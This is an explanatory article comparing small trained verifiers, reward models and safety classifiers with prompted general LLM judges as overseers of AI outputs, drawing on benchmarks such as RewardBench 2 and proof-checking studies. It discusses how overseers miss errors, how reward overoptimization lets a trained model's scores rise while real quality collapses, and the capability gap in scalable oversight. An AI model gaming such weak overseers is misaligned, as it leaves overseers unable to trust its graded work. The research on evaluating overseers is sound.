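# Small Specialized Verifiers and General Frontier Models as Overseers of AI

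## What is a specialized verifier, and what is a general judge?

Large language models produce far more text than people can check, so developers increasingly use other AI models to judge it. A model in that role is an *overseer*, and the model whose outputs it judges is the *overseen model*. A *specialized verifier* is an overseer that developers have trained on labelled judgments to give one kind of verdict well, such as whether a math solution is correct or a message is harmful. A *general judge* is a general-purpose language model that developers instruct through a prompt, with no training for that particular verdict.

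Two overseers can score the same answer very differently. In one grade-school problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and signs up for Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The bundle costs $16, so Tim saves $34. A language model priced the bundle at $8, as if $10 covered both services before the discount, and answered $42. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports how two overseers scored this solution. The first outputs only an estimated probability that the solution is correct, and it gave 0.999. The second writes out a check of each step before giving its estimate. It found the pricing error and gave 0.0015.

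Both of those overseers were specialized verifiers. Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as a general judge. They gave it a prompt that began "You are a math teacher. Grade the Solution, verifying correctness step by step." and told it to end with a yes or no. Across their math tests, Gemini picked out correct solutions less reliably than the trained verifiers, though this version dates from 2023.

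### What the verdict is for

In reinforcement learning, the overseen model answers a question several times, the overseer scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, an algorithm that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes as widely used, weights each answer by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and the overseer accepts only those two, the right answers get +1 each and the wrong ones −1 each. If the overseer also accepts one wrong answer, the three accepted answers get +0.58 each and the remaining one gets −1.73, so training reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. Over many rounds this can end in overoptimization, where the overseer's scores keep rising while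 true quality stalls or falls.

An overseer can also help without any further training of the overseen model. In *best-of-N selection*, the overseen model writes N answers, the overseer scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the user. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), an influential early example, used 100 answers per problem. The method doubles as a test of overseers: keep the answers fixed, swap the overseer and count how often the chosen answer is right. To avoid depending on one lucky draw, researchers can sample a pool of N answers and average over every possible subset of size k. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) does this without listing the subsets one by one. Rank the answers from the highest score down, and let $a_j$ be 1 if the answer in place $j$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average success rate is then:

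$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} a_j \cdot \frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

An answer wins only in subsets where the other k − 1 members all rank below it. The numerator counts those subsets, and the denominator counts all subsets of size k. Suppose the overseer ranks four answers in the order wrong, right, right, wrong. Best-of-2 then succeeds in 3 of the 6 possible pairs (50%). Best-of-4 succeeds 0% of the time because the overseer ranks a wrong answer first, so more candidates help only if the answers at the top of the ranking are right.

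Blocking and flagging happen while people are using the system. A blocking overseer stops a request or response before it goes through, so users have to wait while it decides. A flagging overseer sends the case for review, so its mistakes waste reviewers' time.

### How the main kinds work

A *reward model* gives an answer a score. Developers typically build one by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a number in place of the next word. The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which answer a person or another model preferred. Such a label carries no information about how good either answer is, so training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$, Malik, Pyatkin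 and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, write it as:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training minimizes the loss $\log(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, averaged over the pairs. If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first is about 82%. If the annotator does prefer the first, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator prefers the second, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the second answer's score and lowers the first's. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction and the same loss, because only the gap matters. A Bradley–Terry score can therefore rank answers to one prompt, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good.

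The verifier that gave Tim's answer 0.999 is a related kind of model called an *outcome reward model*. It learns from individual solutions labeled right or wrong, rather than from pairs, and its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. How well such estimates match real frequencies is called calibration. The labels usually come from checking only the final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* notes that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and these are still labeled right in the training set.

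A *process reward model* scores every step instead. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these into a score for the whole solution. Four steps at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 give 0.28, so one doubtful step is enough to make the whole score low. But ten steps at 0.95 each give only 0.60, so a long, sound solution can rank below a short one with weaker steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the average and the minimum of the step scores as alternatives to the product.

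What counts as a bad step is not always obvious. Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first mistake. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate whole proofs, because the first mistake is often trivial and the error that invalidates the proof comes later. Math-Shepherd, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, labels steps without people. It has a model continue from a given step many times and labels the step with the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that process reward models of this sort measure whether a step *could* lead to the right answer rather than whether it is correct.

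An *answer checker* has an easier job, since it receives a reference answer along with the question and the response. It still has to handle answers in unexpected forms. For example, a formula may be mathematically equal to the reference answer but still be wrong because the question asked for the simplified form. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained checkers with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These checkers label each response correct, incorrect or "invalid", which covers responses that break off or repeat themselves endlessly.

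A *safety classifier* takes a user's request, a model's response or both, and returns a label such as safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category of harm. If the output is a probability, the operator chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares such classifiers with general models at detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

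General judges need only a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known one for comparing two chatbot answers. Under this prompt, the judge must consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, avoid favoring an answer for its position or length, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format. Developers can change the standard by editing the prompt, whereas a specialized verifier might need new labels and another training run. But Kong and colleagues point to extensive evidence that general judges' verdicts shift with the wording of the prompt.

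A *reasoning judge* writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and it can be specialized or general. The one that caught Tim's error was specialized. It writes 32 checks, ends each by asking whether the answer is correct, and averages the probability of "Yes". A verifier that outputs only a score has no comparable way to use extra computing time on a hard case. On a harder algebra problem, however, the same type of judge, trained only on grade-school math, found the faulty step in one written check but only narrowly rejected the answer, with an average "Yes" probability of 0.438 over all its checks. Process reward models can reason too. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one version that gives only a verdict on each step and another that writes a rationale before each verdict.

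### Size, specialization and relative capability

The contrast between a small verifier and a large judge combines three properties: how many parameters the overseer has, whether it was trained for the kind of verdict it gives, and how capable it is relative to the model it oversees. A general chat model with 3 billion parameters is small but not specialized. The proof checker that Kong and colleagues trained is specialized, but at 35 billion parameters it isn't tiny. Lightman and colleagues built both their largest verifiers and the model that wrote the solutions from GPT-4, so those verifiers were specialized but had nearly the same underlying capability as the model they checked.

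Comparing models of the same size helps show what specialization does. *When To Solve, When To Verify* compares two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems. One had extra training on written checks by GPT-4o, and the other got two worked examples in its prompt. The trained version reached similar results with up to 16 times less computation. Liu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter checker was right 87.5% of the time, against 57.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size. That gap probably overstates the specialist's advantage, because they removed every case on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, leaving cases that were bound to be hard for Qwen2.5. On the hard part of another group's benchmark, the gap was smaller but still large, at 88.1% against 65.4%.

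An overseer's relative capability depends on the model it oversees, so it can change while the overseer stays the same. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters, scores 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark whose solutions come from weak to middling models. Pandit and colleagues tested it on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and it scored 37.3. The problems were also harder, so the stronger models don't explain the whole drop, but the score fell even though the overseer was large and specialized. The *capability gap* between an overseer and a stronger system is the central difficulty for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their overseers.

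### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

An overseer can fail by letting a bad output through or by rejecting a good one. The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects or flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects or flags. Imagine two overseers that each judge 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs rejected | 90 | 70 |
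| Bad outputs accepted | 10 | 30 |
| Good outputs accepted | 70 | 90 |
| Good outputs rejected | 30 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A and B are equally accurate but make opposite errors. A misses few bad outputs but rejects many good ones, while B accepts more of both. Their accuracy is equal only when good and bad outputs are evenly split. If only 10 outputs in 10,000 are bad, A catches 9 of them and raises 2,997 false alarms, while B catches 7 and raises 999. A's accuracy is then 70% and B's is 90%.

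Real overseers differ in much the same way. In one analysis by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. The 35-billion-parameter model they later trained as a checker rejected only 17 valid proofs before that training, but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a mistake.

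Accuracy can even hide an overseer that does nothing. In *BioPRM* (2026), which concerns errors in the steps of biology lab protocols, answering "correct" every time gives 88.53% accuracy and a catch rate of zero. To guard against this, many papers report *balanced F1*, the harmonic mean of the catch rate $c$ and the share of good outputs accepted, which is one minus the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2\,c\,(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

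An overseer that accepts everything gets a balanced F1 of zero, whereas a plain average of the two rates would give it 50%. On single proof steps, Llama-3.3-70B has a plain average of 54.3 and a balanced F1 of 18.4 in tests by Pandit and colleagues, who found that weak verifiers mark nearly every step correct. Balanced F1 still doesn't show which kind of error an overseer makes more often, so Overseers A and B both get 79%.

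The "positive" class differs between papers. In *BioPRM* it is an error, so a false positive is a sound step that the overseer flagged. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers checking answers to questions about medical images, positive means that the verifier accepts the answer, so a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepted. The catch rate is therefore called "recall" or "detection rate" in some papers and "true negative rate" in others.

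### The case for each

The main arguments for specialized verifiers are cost, speed and focus. Training devotes all of a small model's limited capacity to one kind of verdict, and the model can check every output where a large one might be affordable only for a sample. On content moderation, *BELLS-O* finds both specialized classifiers and general models in the leading group, with the specialized ones typically answering faster. However, training labels can be expensive. Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 annotations from experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and a new kind of verdict would need a new set.

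General judges can apply broad knowledge and reasoning to cases that nobody foresaw when collecting labels, and they can follow new instructions without retraining. Specialized verifiers sometimes can't follow new instructions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the usual prompts with one from another benchmark, two families of answer checkers from other developers stopped following instructions altogether. The general models still gave usable verdicts, though mostly somewhat less accurate ones. So did Liu and colleagues' own checkers, which were trained on deliberately varied prompts.

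## Which is better at choosing the preferred answer?

Researchers have scored both trained reward models and general judges on the RewardBench 2 test. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scores higher overall than GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its lead over Haiku 4.5, the strongest of the three, comes entirely from one of the test's domains, and it scores well below Haiku 4.5 in math.

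### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in June 2025, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with four answers. Only one is right, so guessing gets 25%. The domains differ in how the right answer was established:

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Models wrote ordinary answers as well as answers with subtle errors. Two language models then judged each answer independently, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which the two agreed.
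- **Precise instruction following (160).** Each prompt includes a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks whether an answer obeys it.
- **Math (183).** The questions run from middle-school physics to college calculus. A majority vote among models suggested the right answers, and people checked every item.
- **Safety (450).** The overseer has to recognize when a model should refuse and when it should comply. GPT-4o graded the answers against written rules, and people checked every item.
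- **Focus (495).** One answer responds to the user's prompt, while the other three respond to slightly altered versions of it and so miss the point. People checked the method but not every item.
- **Ties (102).** These questions have several right answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. A good overseer scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a bigger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

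The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

Some papers report much higher scores on RewardBench 2 because they changed the format. For example, *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way choice into three two-way comparisons, where random guessing is right 50% of the time. If a judge had an independent 90% chance of getting each comparison right, it would pick the best of four only 73% of the time.

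### The best trained reward model

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. The best general judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scores 76.5%. The Skywork model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and its developers put most of their work into the data (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*).

They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage covered about 1 million pairs in eight rounds. People labeled a trusted set, and they could search the web, run code or consult chatbots as long as they made the final decision themselves. The team then tested its current reward model on the trusted set and looked for similar unlabeled pairs, fetching more where the model did worse. They fetched one similar pair if the model gave the right answer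 a 90% probability and eight if it gave 50% or less. Language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage was automated. The team kept pairs whose existing label agreed with the reward model and sent the rest to language models. As a further check, they used a second reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

The series has eight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Among the versions built on Qwen3, scores rise with size, from 61.3% at 0.6 billion to 68.3% at 1.7 billion, 75.5% at 4 billion and 78.2% at 8 billion. The starting model matters too, since the winning version also has 8 billion parameters but is built on Llama 3.1. An experimental version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and it reached 86.5%.

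### How far better prompting gets a general judge

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried to improve general judges without fine-tuning. In their baseline, GPT-5.4 gave each answer one whole-number score from 1 to 10, with reasoning mode off. A tie for the best answer counted as a mistake.

| Technique with GPT-5.4 | Accuracy | Relative cost |
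|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| Add a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| Average eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| Criterion and eight scores | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| Show an already scored example, eight scores | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| All of the above, plus scores from GPT-5.4 mini | 82.6% | 6.8× |
| Blend GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini scores* | 80.2% | 6.1× |
| Use more GPT-5.4 scores where the mini model's scores vary* | 74.9% | 1.6× |

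*Measured on a held-out fifth of the prompts.

The criterion depends on the domain. For math, the judge is told to focus on whether the reasoning is valid and the final answer accurate, and adding this criterion alone raised GPT-5.4's math score from 61.2% to 73.2%. Lail and Markham took the domain from the benchmark's labels, so a judge in real use would first have to identify the domain of each question.

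Averaging helps partly because whole-number scores often tie. With eight scores per answer, the tie rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. A reward model outputs decimals and almost never ties, so some of GPT-5.4's original deficit came from the coarse scale rather than bad judgment. Cheaper models gained more from averaging, with GPT-5.4 mini improving by 14.4 points and GPT-5.4 nano by 19.1, compared with 9.8 for the full model. Averaging three scores gives about 70% of the benefit.

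The best result came from a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 85.8% with the criterion and eight scores, at 1.3 times the baseline cost.

### Domain by domain

GPT-5.4's 83.6% looks almost level with Skywork's 84.1%, but Lail and Markham left out Ties and pooled all the remaining prompts instead of averaging the domains. Calculated their way, Skywork gets about 89%. The individual domains are easier to compare:

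| Domain | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4, criterion and eight scores | Haiku 4.5, criterion and eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 89.1 | 86.1 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 79.2 | 89.6 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | – | – |

Haiku 4.5 is 12 points ahead of Skywork in math, slightly ahead in factuality and instruction following, and slightly behind in safety. Skywork's only large lead is in Focus, where it is 16 points ahead. Without the Focus prompts, Haiku would lead 87.1% to 85.5%.

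It's unclear how much weight Focus deserves. Noticing that an answer has missed the point is useful, but nobody checked the Focus items one by one. Malik and colleagues also found that Focus scores predicted how well a reward model picks answers on other tasks less accurately than most other scores did. They suggest that those tasks didn't require the same skill.

Haiku's lead in math doesn't extend to every general judge or every benchmark. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting scores 86.2% overall and Skywork scores 80.0%, according to Liu and colleagues. But Skywork is slightly better than o3-mini in math (89.3% to 87.5%) and clearly better on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%). It is worse on reasoning (75.5% to 89.8%) and coding (78.6% to 100%). Since Lail and Markham kept reasoning off throughout, their scores for GPT-5.4 and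 Haiku 4.5 may be well below what those models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since then.

### What size buys

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained reward models with 400 million parameters and tested them on the original RewardBench, an easier benchmark with two answers per prompt. The models belong to an older type that fills in missing words. Each received the prompt and both answers, followed by "The better option is choice" and a blank to fill in.

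Pan trained one small model for each of three domains. The models averaged 86.4% accuracy, against 91.0% for a reward model 175 times larger. They were slightly ahead in reasoning (91.2% to 90.6%), a little behind in safety (89.3% to 92.8%) and far behind in chat (78.8% to 89.7%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general judge from 2024, also averaged 86.4%.

A single 400-million-parameter model trained for all three domains scored 75.6%. Three specialists with 150 million parameters each scored 78.4%, so at this scale narrowing each model's task helped more than making the model larger. Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the large reward model isn't quite fair, because the official test has reward models score each answer without seeing the other.

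### What training buys

Comparing a judge with the model it started from is the cleanest way to measure the value of training. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, using 2.5 million examples of five kinds of judging task. For each example, the model wrote four judgments. The team kept one that reached the known correct verdict, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with new examples. FARE-20B started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B.

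| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench (resisting style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |

(The JudgeBench scores here aren't comparable with Skywork's, because a judge had to pick the same answer in both orders.)

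On the first four tests, training added between 0.6 and 6.5 points, but the larger untrained model still scored higher. GPT-5 was far ahead on reasoning. On tool use, training added 15 points, which put FARE-20B slightly above GPT-5, and FARE-8B scored higher still, at 80.3%. The training set included many tool calls with errors the team had inserted, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type. Spotting these errors is a narrow skill, and examples are easy to produce in bulk.

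Training can improve a judge more when the standard is a matter of taste. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used pairs of short stories from Reddit. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which story got more votes and treated it as the gold-standard judge, although it agreed with the votes only 79% of the time. An untrained 4-billion-parameter judge matched the gold standard's choices 60.0% of the time. Reinforcement learning on about 21,800 labeled pairs raised this to 83.2%, whereas imitating a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached only 64.7%. A general model is probably poor at predicting which stories Reddit users will vote for, so it can learn more from labels here than in math.

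The quality of the labels matters more than their number. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, their reward model did not improve. In a smaller experiment, filtering the data with language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, while human filtering added 2.3. Training on just 290,000 curated pairs enabled an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

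### What judging compute buys

Repeated scoring improved GPT-5.4's result by almost 10 points, but it helps much less with judges that choose directly between two answers and so can't produce ties. Xu and colleagues report that a majority vote over 32 verdicts raised J1-70B, another trained judge, from 72.8% to 73.6%. FARE-20B gained up to 3.3 points on one set of questions and lost 2 points on a set of coding problems.

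More computing also doesn't help when the judge looks for the wrong things. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RubricBench* from 1,147 pairs of answers in existing benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and favored pairs likely to mislead a judge. In many, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident. General judges scored between 38.8% (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 57.3% (Gemini 3 Pro), while guessing would score 50%. Trained judges weren't much better, and the best of them, FARE-20B, scored 54.5%. Because Zhang and colleagues selected for difficulty, these scores are a poor guide to how judges perform on ordinary pairs.

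They then had the general judges work from a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no requirements for a good answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.5% with one written by people who had seen only the question. The gap was 22 to 28 points for all seven models tested this way.

One user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

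Sampling more model-written rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two requirements written by people, and 85.3% with eight. These large gains on RubricBench required human work on every question. Lail and Markham's criteria were also written by people, but they used a single sentence for a whole domain, which added only about 2 points once GPT-5.4 was averaging eight scores.

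### Labels and contamination

General models helped to label RewardBench 2, which could favor general judges. In Factuality, an answer counts as accurate only if two language models both label it accurate, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as those two would get credit for them. But language models also labeled much of Skywork's training data, so Skywork may have inherited similar mistakes. The labels for instruction following and math depend least on models' judgments, because a program checks the instruction-following answers and people checked every math item. Haiku 4.5 and Skywork are about level on instruction following, but Haiku is clearly ahead in math, so biased labels don't explain its lead there.

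Contamination, where a model has already trained on the test questions, is harder to rule out. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished before RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues also found no overlap between the prompts and twenty common tests of chat models, but that doesn't show whether the prompts appear in anyone's training data. RewardBench 2 came out too late for Liu and colleagues to include it in the average they tracked while training Skywork, so Skywork probably wasn't tuned to it. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 came out after the benchmark and could have trained on it.

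The original RewardBench, on which Pan tested the tiny models, is less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models when used in training.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

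Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 mostly also do better at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher score did not always mean better results. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model against 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% worked about equally well. Some of the top scorers did worse than these because they were built from a different base model than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

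In an experiment from *R-Align* (2026), the general model Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a larger judge trained to reason before giving its verdict, had similar benchmark scores. Each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. The model kept improving under Qwen3-14B, but under RRM-32B its actual performance collapsed while the judge's scores for it kept rising.

Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that only output a verdict, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained better story writers, as rated by the same gold standard. The average gap at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained better writers at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training, when its accuracy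 was 82.3%.

Judge size did help. Each doubling in size was associated with about 136 more Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. A 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge was the best trainer for a 4-billion-parameter writer.

The result about reasoning is less certain, because the two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods and the gold standard was a verdict-only model from the same family. When Raychev and colleagues had another, larger judge compare the stories, it preferred those from verdict-only training in only 42 of 80 cases. Calling those stories better may also overstate their quality, since in one setting 94% of them opened with the same line.

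Accuracy predicts training results poorly partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings do no harm in reinforcement learning and some even help. Weighting each error by the harm it does usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

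## Which is better at checking reasoning and proofs?

When a reference answer is available, checkers with a few billion parameters have matched or beaten much larger general models. Whole proofs are harder to check. Training has brought small and mid-sized models close to the best general models, and in one case past them, but mainly on proofs that resemble the training data. Better prompts, repeated checks and reference solutions also close much of the gap.

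### Checking an answer against a reference

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of overseer on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered every question, usually at great length, and human annotators marked whether each response agreed with the reference answer. The overseers saw the question, the reference answer and either the full response or just its final answer. They could write up to 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) in some tests and about 4,000 in others.

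The strongest specialized verifiers were from the xVerify family. With the full response and the 8-token limit, the 8-billion-parameter version judged 90.0% of responses correctly and accepted 85.5% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size, judged only 83.5% correctly but accepted 93.7% of the correct ones. Since about 45% of all responses were correct, these figures imply that xVerify rejected roughly 94% of the incorrect responses and Qwen roughly 75%. xVerify's strictness hurt it most in mathematics, where one answer can take many equivalent forms. It accepted only 55.8% of the correct math responses, while Qwen accepted 92.0%.

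These results are weak evidence about today's large general models, because the general models tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and all the overseers used a prompt written for xVerify. The reasoning models also gave no valid verdicts under the 8-token limit, because they ran out of tokens before reaching one. With 4,000 tokens, the general model Qwen3-14B scored 91.1%, just above the best specialist's 90.9%, but the larger Qwen3-32B scored only 84.7%.

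Answer checkers can learn to recognize unfamiliar forms of a correct answer. For CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite reference answers in up to three equivalent ways, for example by rearranging a formula or turning a fraction into a decimal, and used algebra software to confirm that the versions matched. Experts also reviewed 5,000 judgments and explained the errors in the faulty ones, and the team built new training examples around more than 20 common kinds of mistake. The 7-billion-parameter checker scored 84.0% without these additions. The rewritten answers added 2.7 points, the mistake-based examples 2.4, and the two together 3.5.

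The finished checkers scored 85.0% at 3 billion parameters and 90.8% at 32 billion, while GPT-4.1, the best general model in the comparison, scored 81.1%. The largest checker's lead over GPT-4.1 was widest in math (84.1% to 66.6%) and narrowest in science (91.8% to 88.4%). This comparison is fairer than the one with Qwen2.5 because GPT-4.1 was not used to select the difficult cases. However, every model had to give its verdict without reasoning first, which probably lowered the general models' scores more.

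Liu and colleagues also used CompassVerifier to supply the reward in reinforcement learning on math problems. The models trained this way solved problems better than those trained with rewards from general models or from Math-Verify, which compares formulas by fixed rules.

### The Open Proof Corpus

A correct final answer can rest on a bad argument, and many problems ask for a proof, with no final answer to compare. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade the reasoning behind models' correct answers to competition problems. When only answers with valid proofs counted, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only 8%.

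The full corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six language models, covering 1,010 problems. Thirteen graders, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect. To produce OPC-R1-8B, Dekoninck and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,733 of these proofs, rewarding it for each verdict that matched the human label.

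| Judge | Competition proofs, one pass | Competition proofs, majority of five | Undergraduate proofs, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 | 76.7 |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 77.0 |
| Same 8B model before training | 70.7 | 71.3 | 72.4 |

The trained model scored 88.1% and GPT-5 scored 90.8%, a difference within the margin of error for 292 test proofs. The labels also contain errors. About a tenth of the corpus had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If graders err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only about 95% of the labels. GPT-5's true accuracy would then be about 95% and the trained model's about 92%.

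The test problems were new to OPC-R1-8B, but they came from the same kinds of competitions as its training problems. Training improved the model by 17 points on the main test, but by less than 5 on 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Almost none of its training problems were at undergraduate level.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested OPC-R1-8B, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-oss-120b as cheap judges of proofs for a new benchmark. It found them either too inaccurate or significantly biased toward the proofs of certain models, so the researchers decided against using language models to judge correctness. Such a bias can change which model ranks first in a benchmark, even if the judge's overall accuracy is high.

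General judges have trouble with their own proofs, too. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the proofs by each of three other models.

### What prompts and reference solutions can do

Small general models can improve a lot without any training. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on olympiad-level proofs without reference solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs caught and the share of valid proofs accepted, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often on average. Rejection rates for valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

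Naik and colleagues noticed two patterns behind these mistakes. Sometimes the judge restated a flawed step in its own words and then approved it. At other times it filled in a missing argument itself and credited the proof with it. One of their prompts uses the second pattern by telling the judge to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs any repairs.

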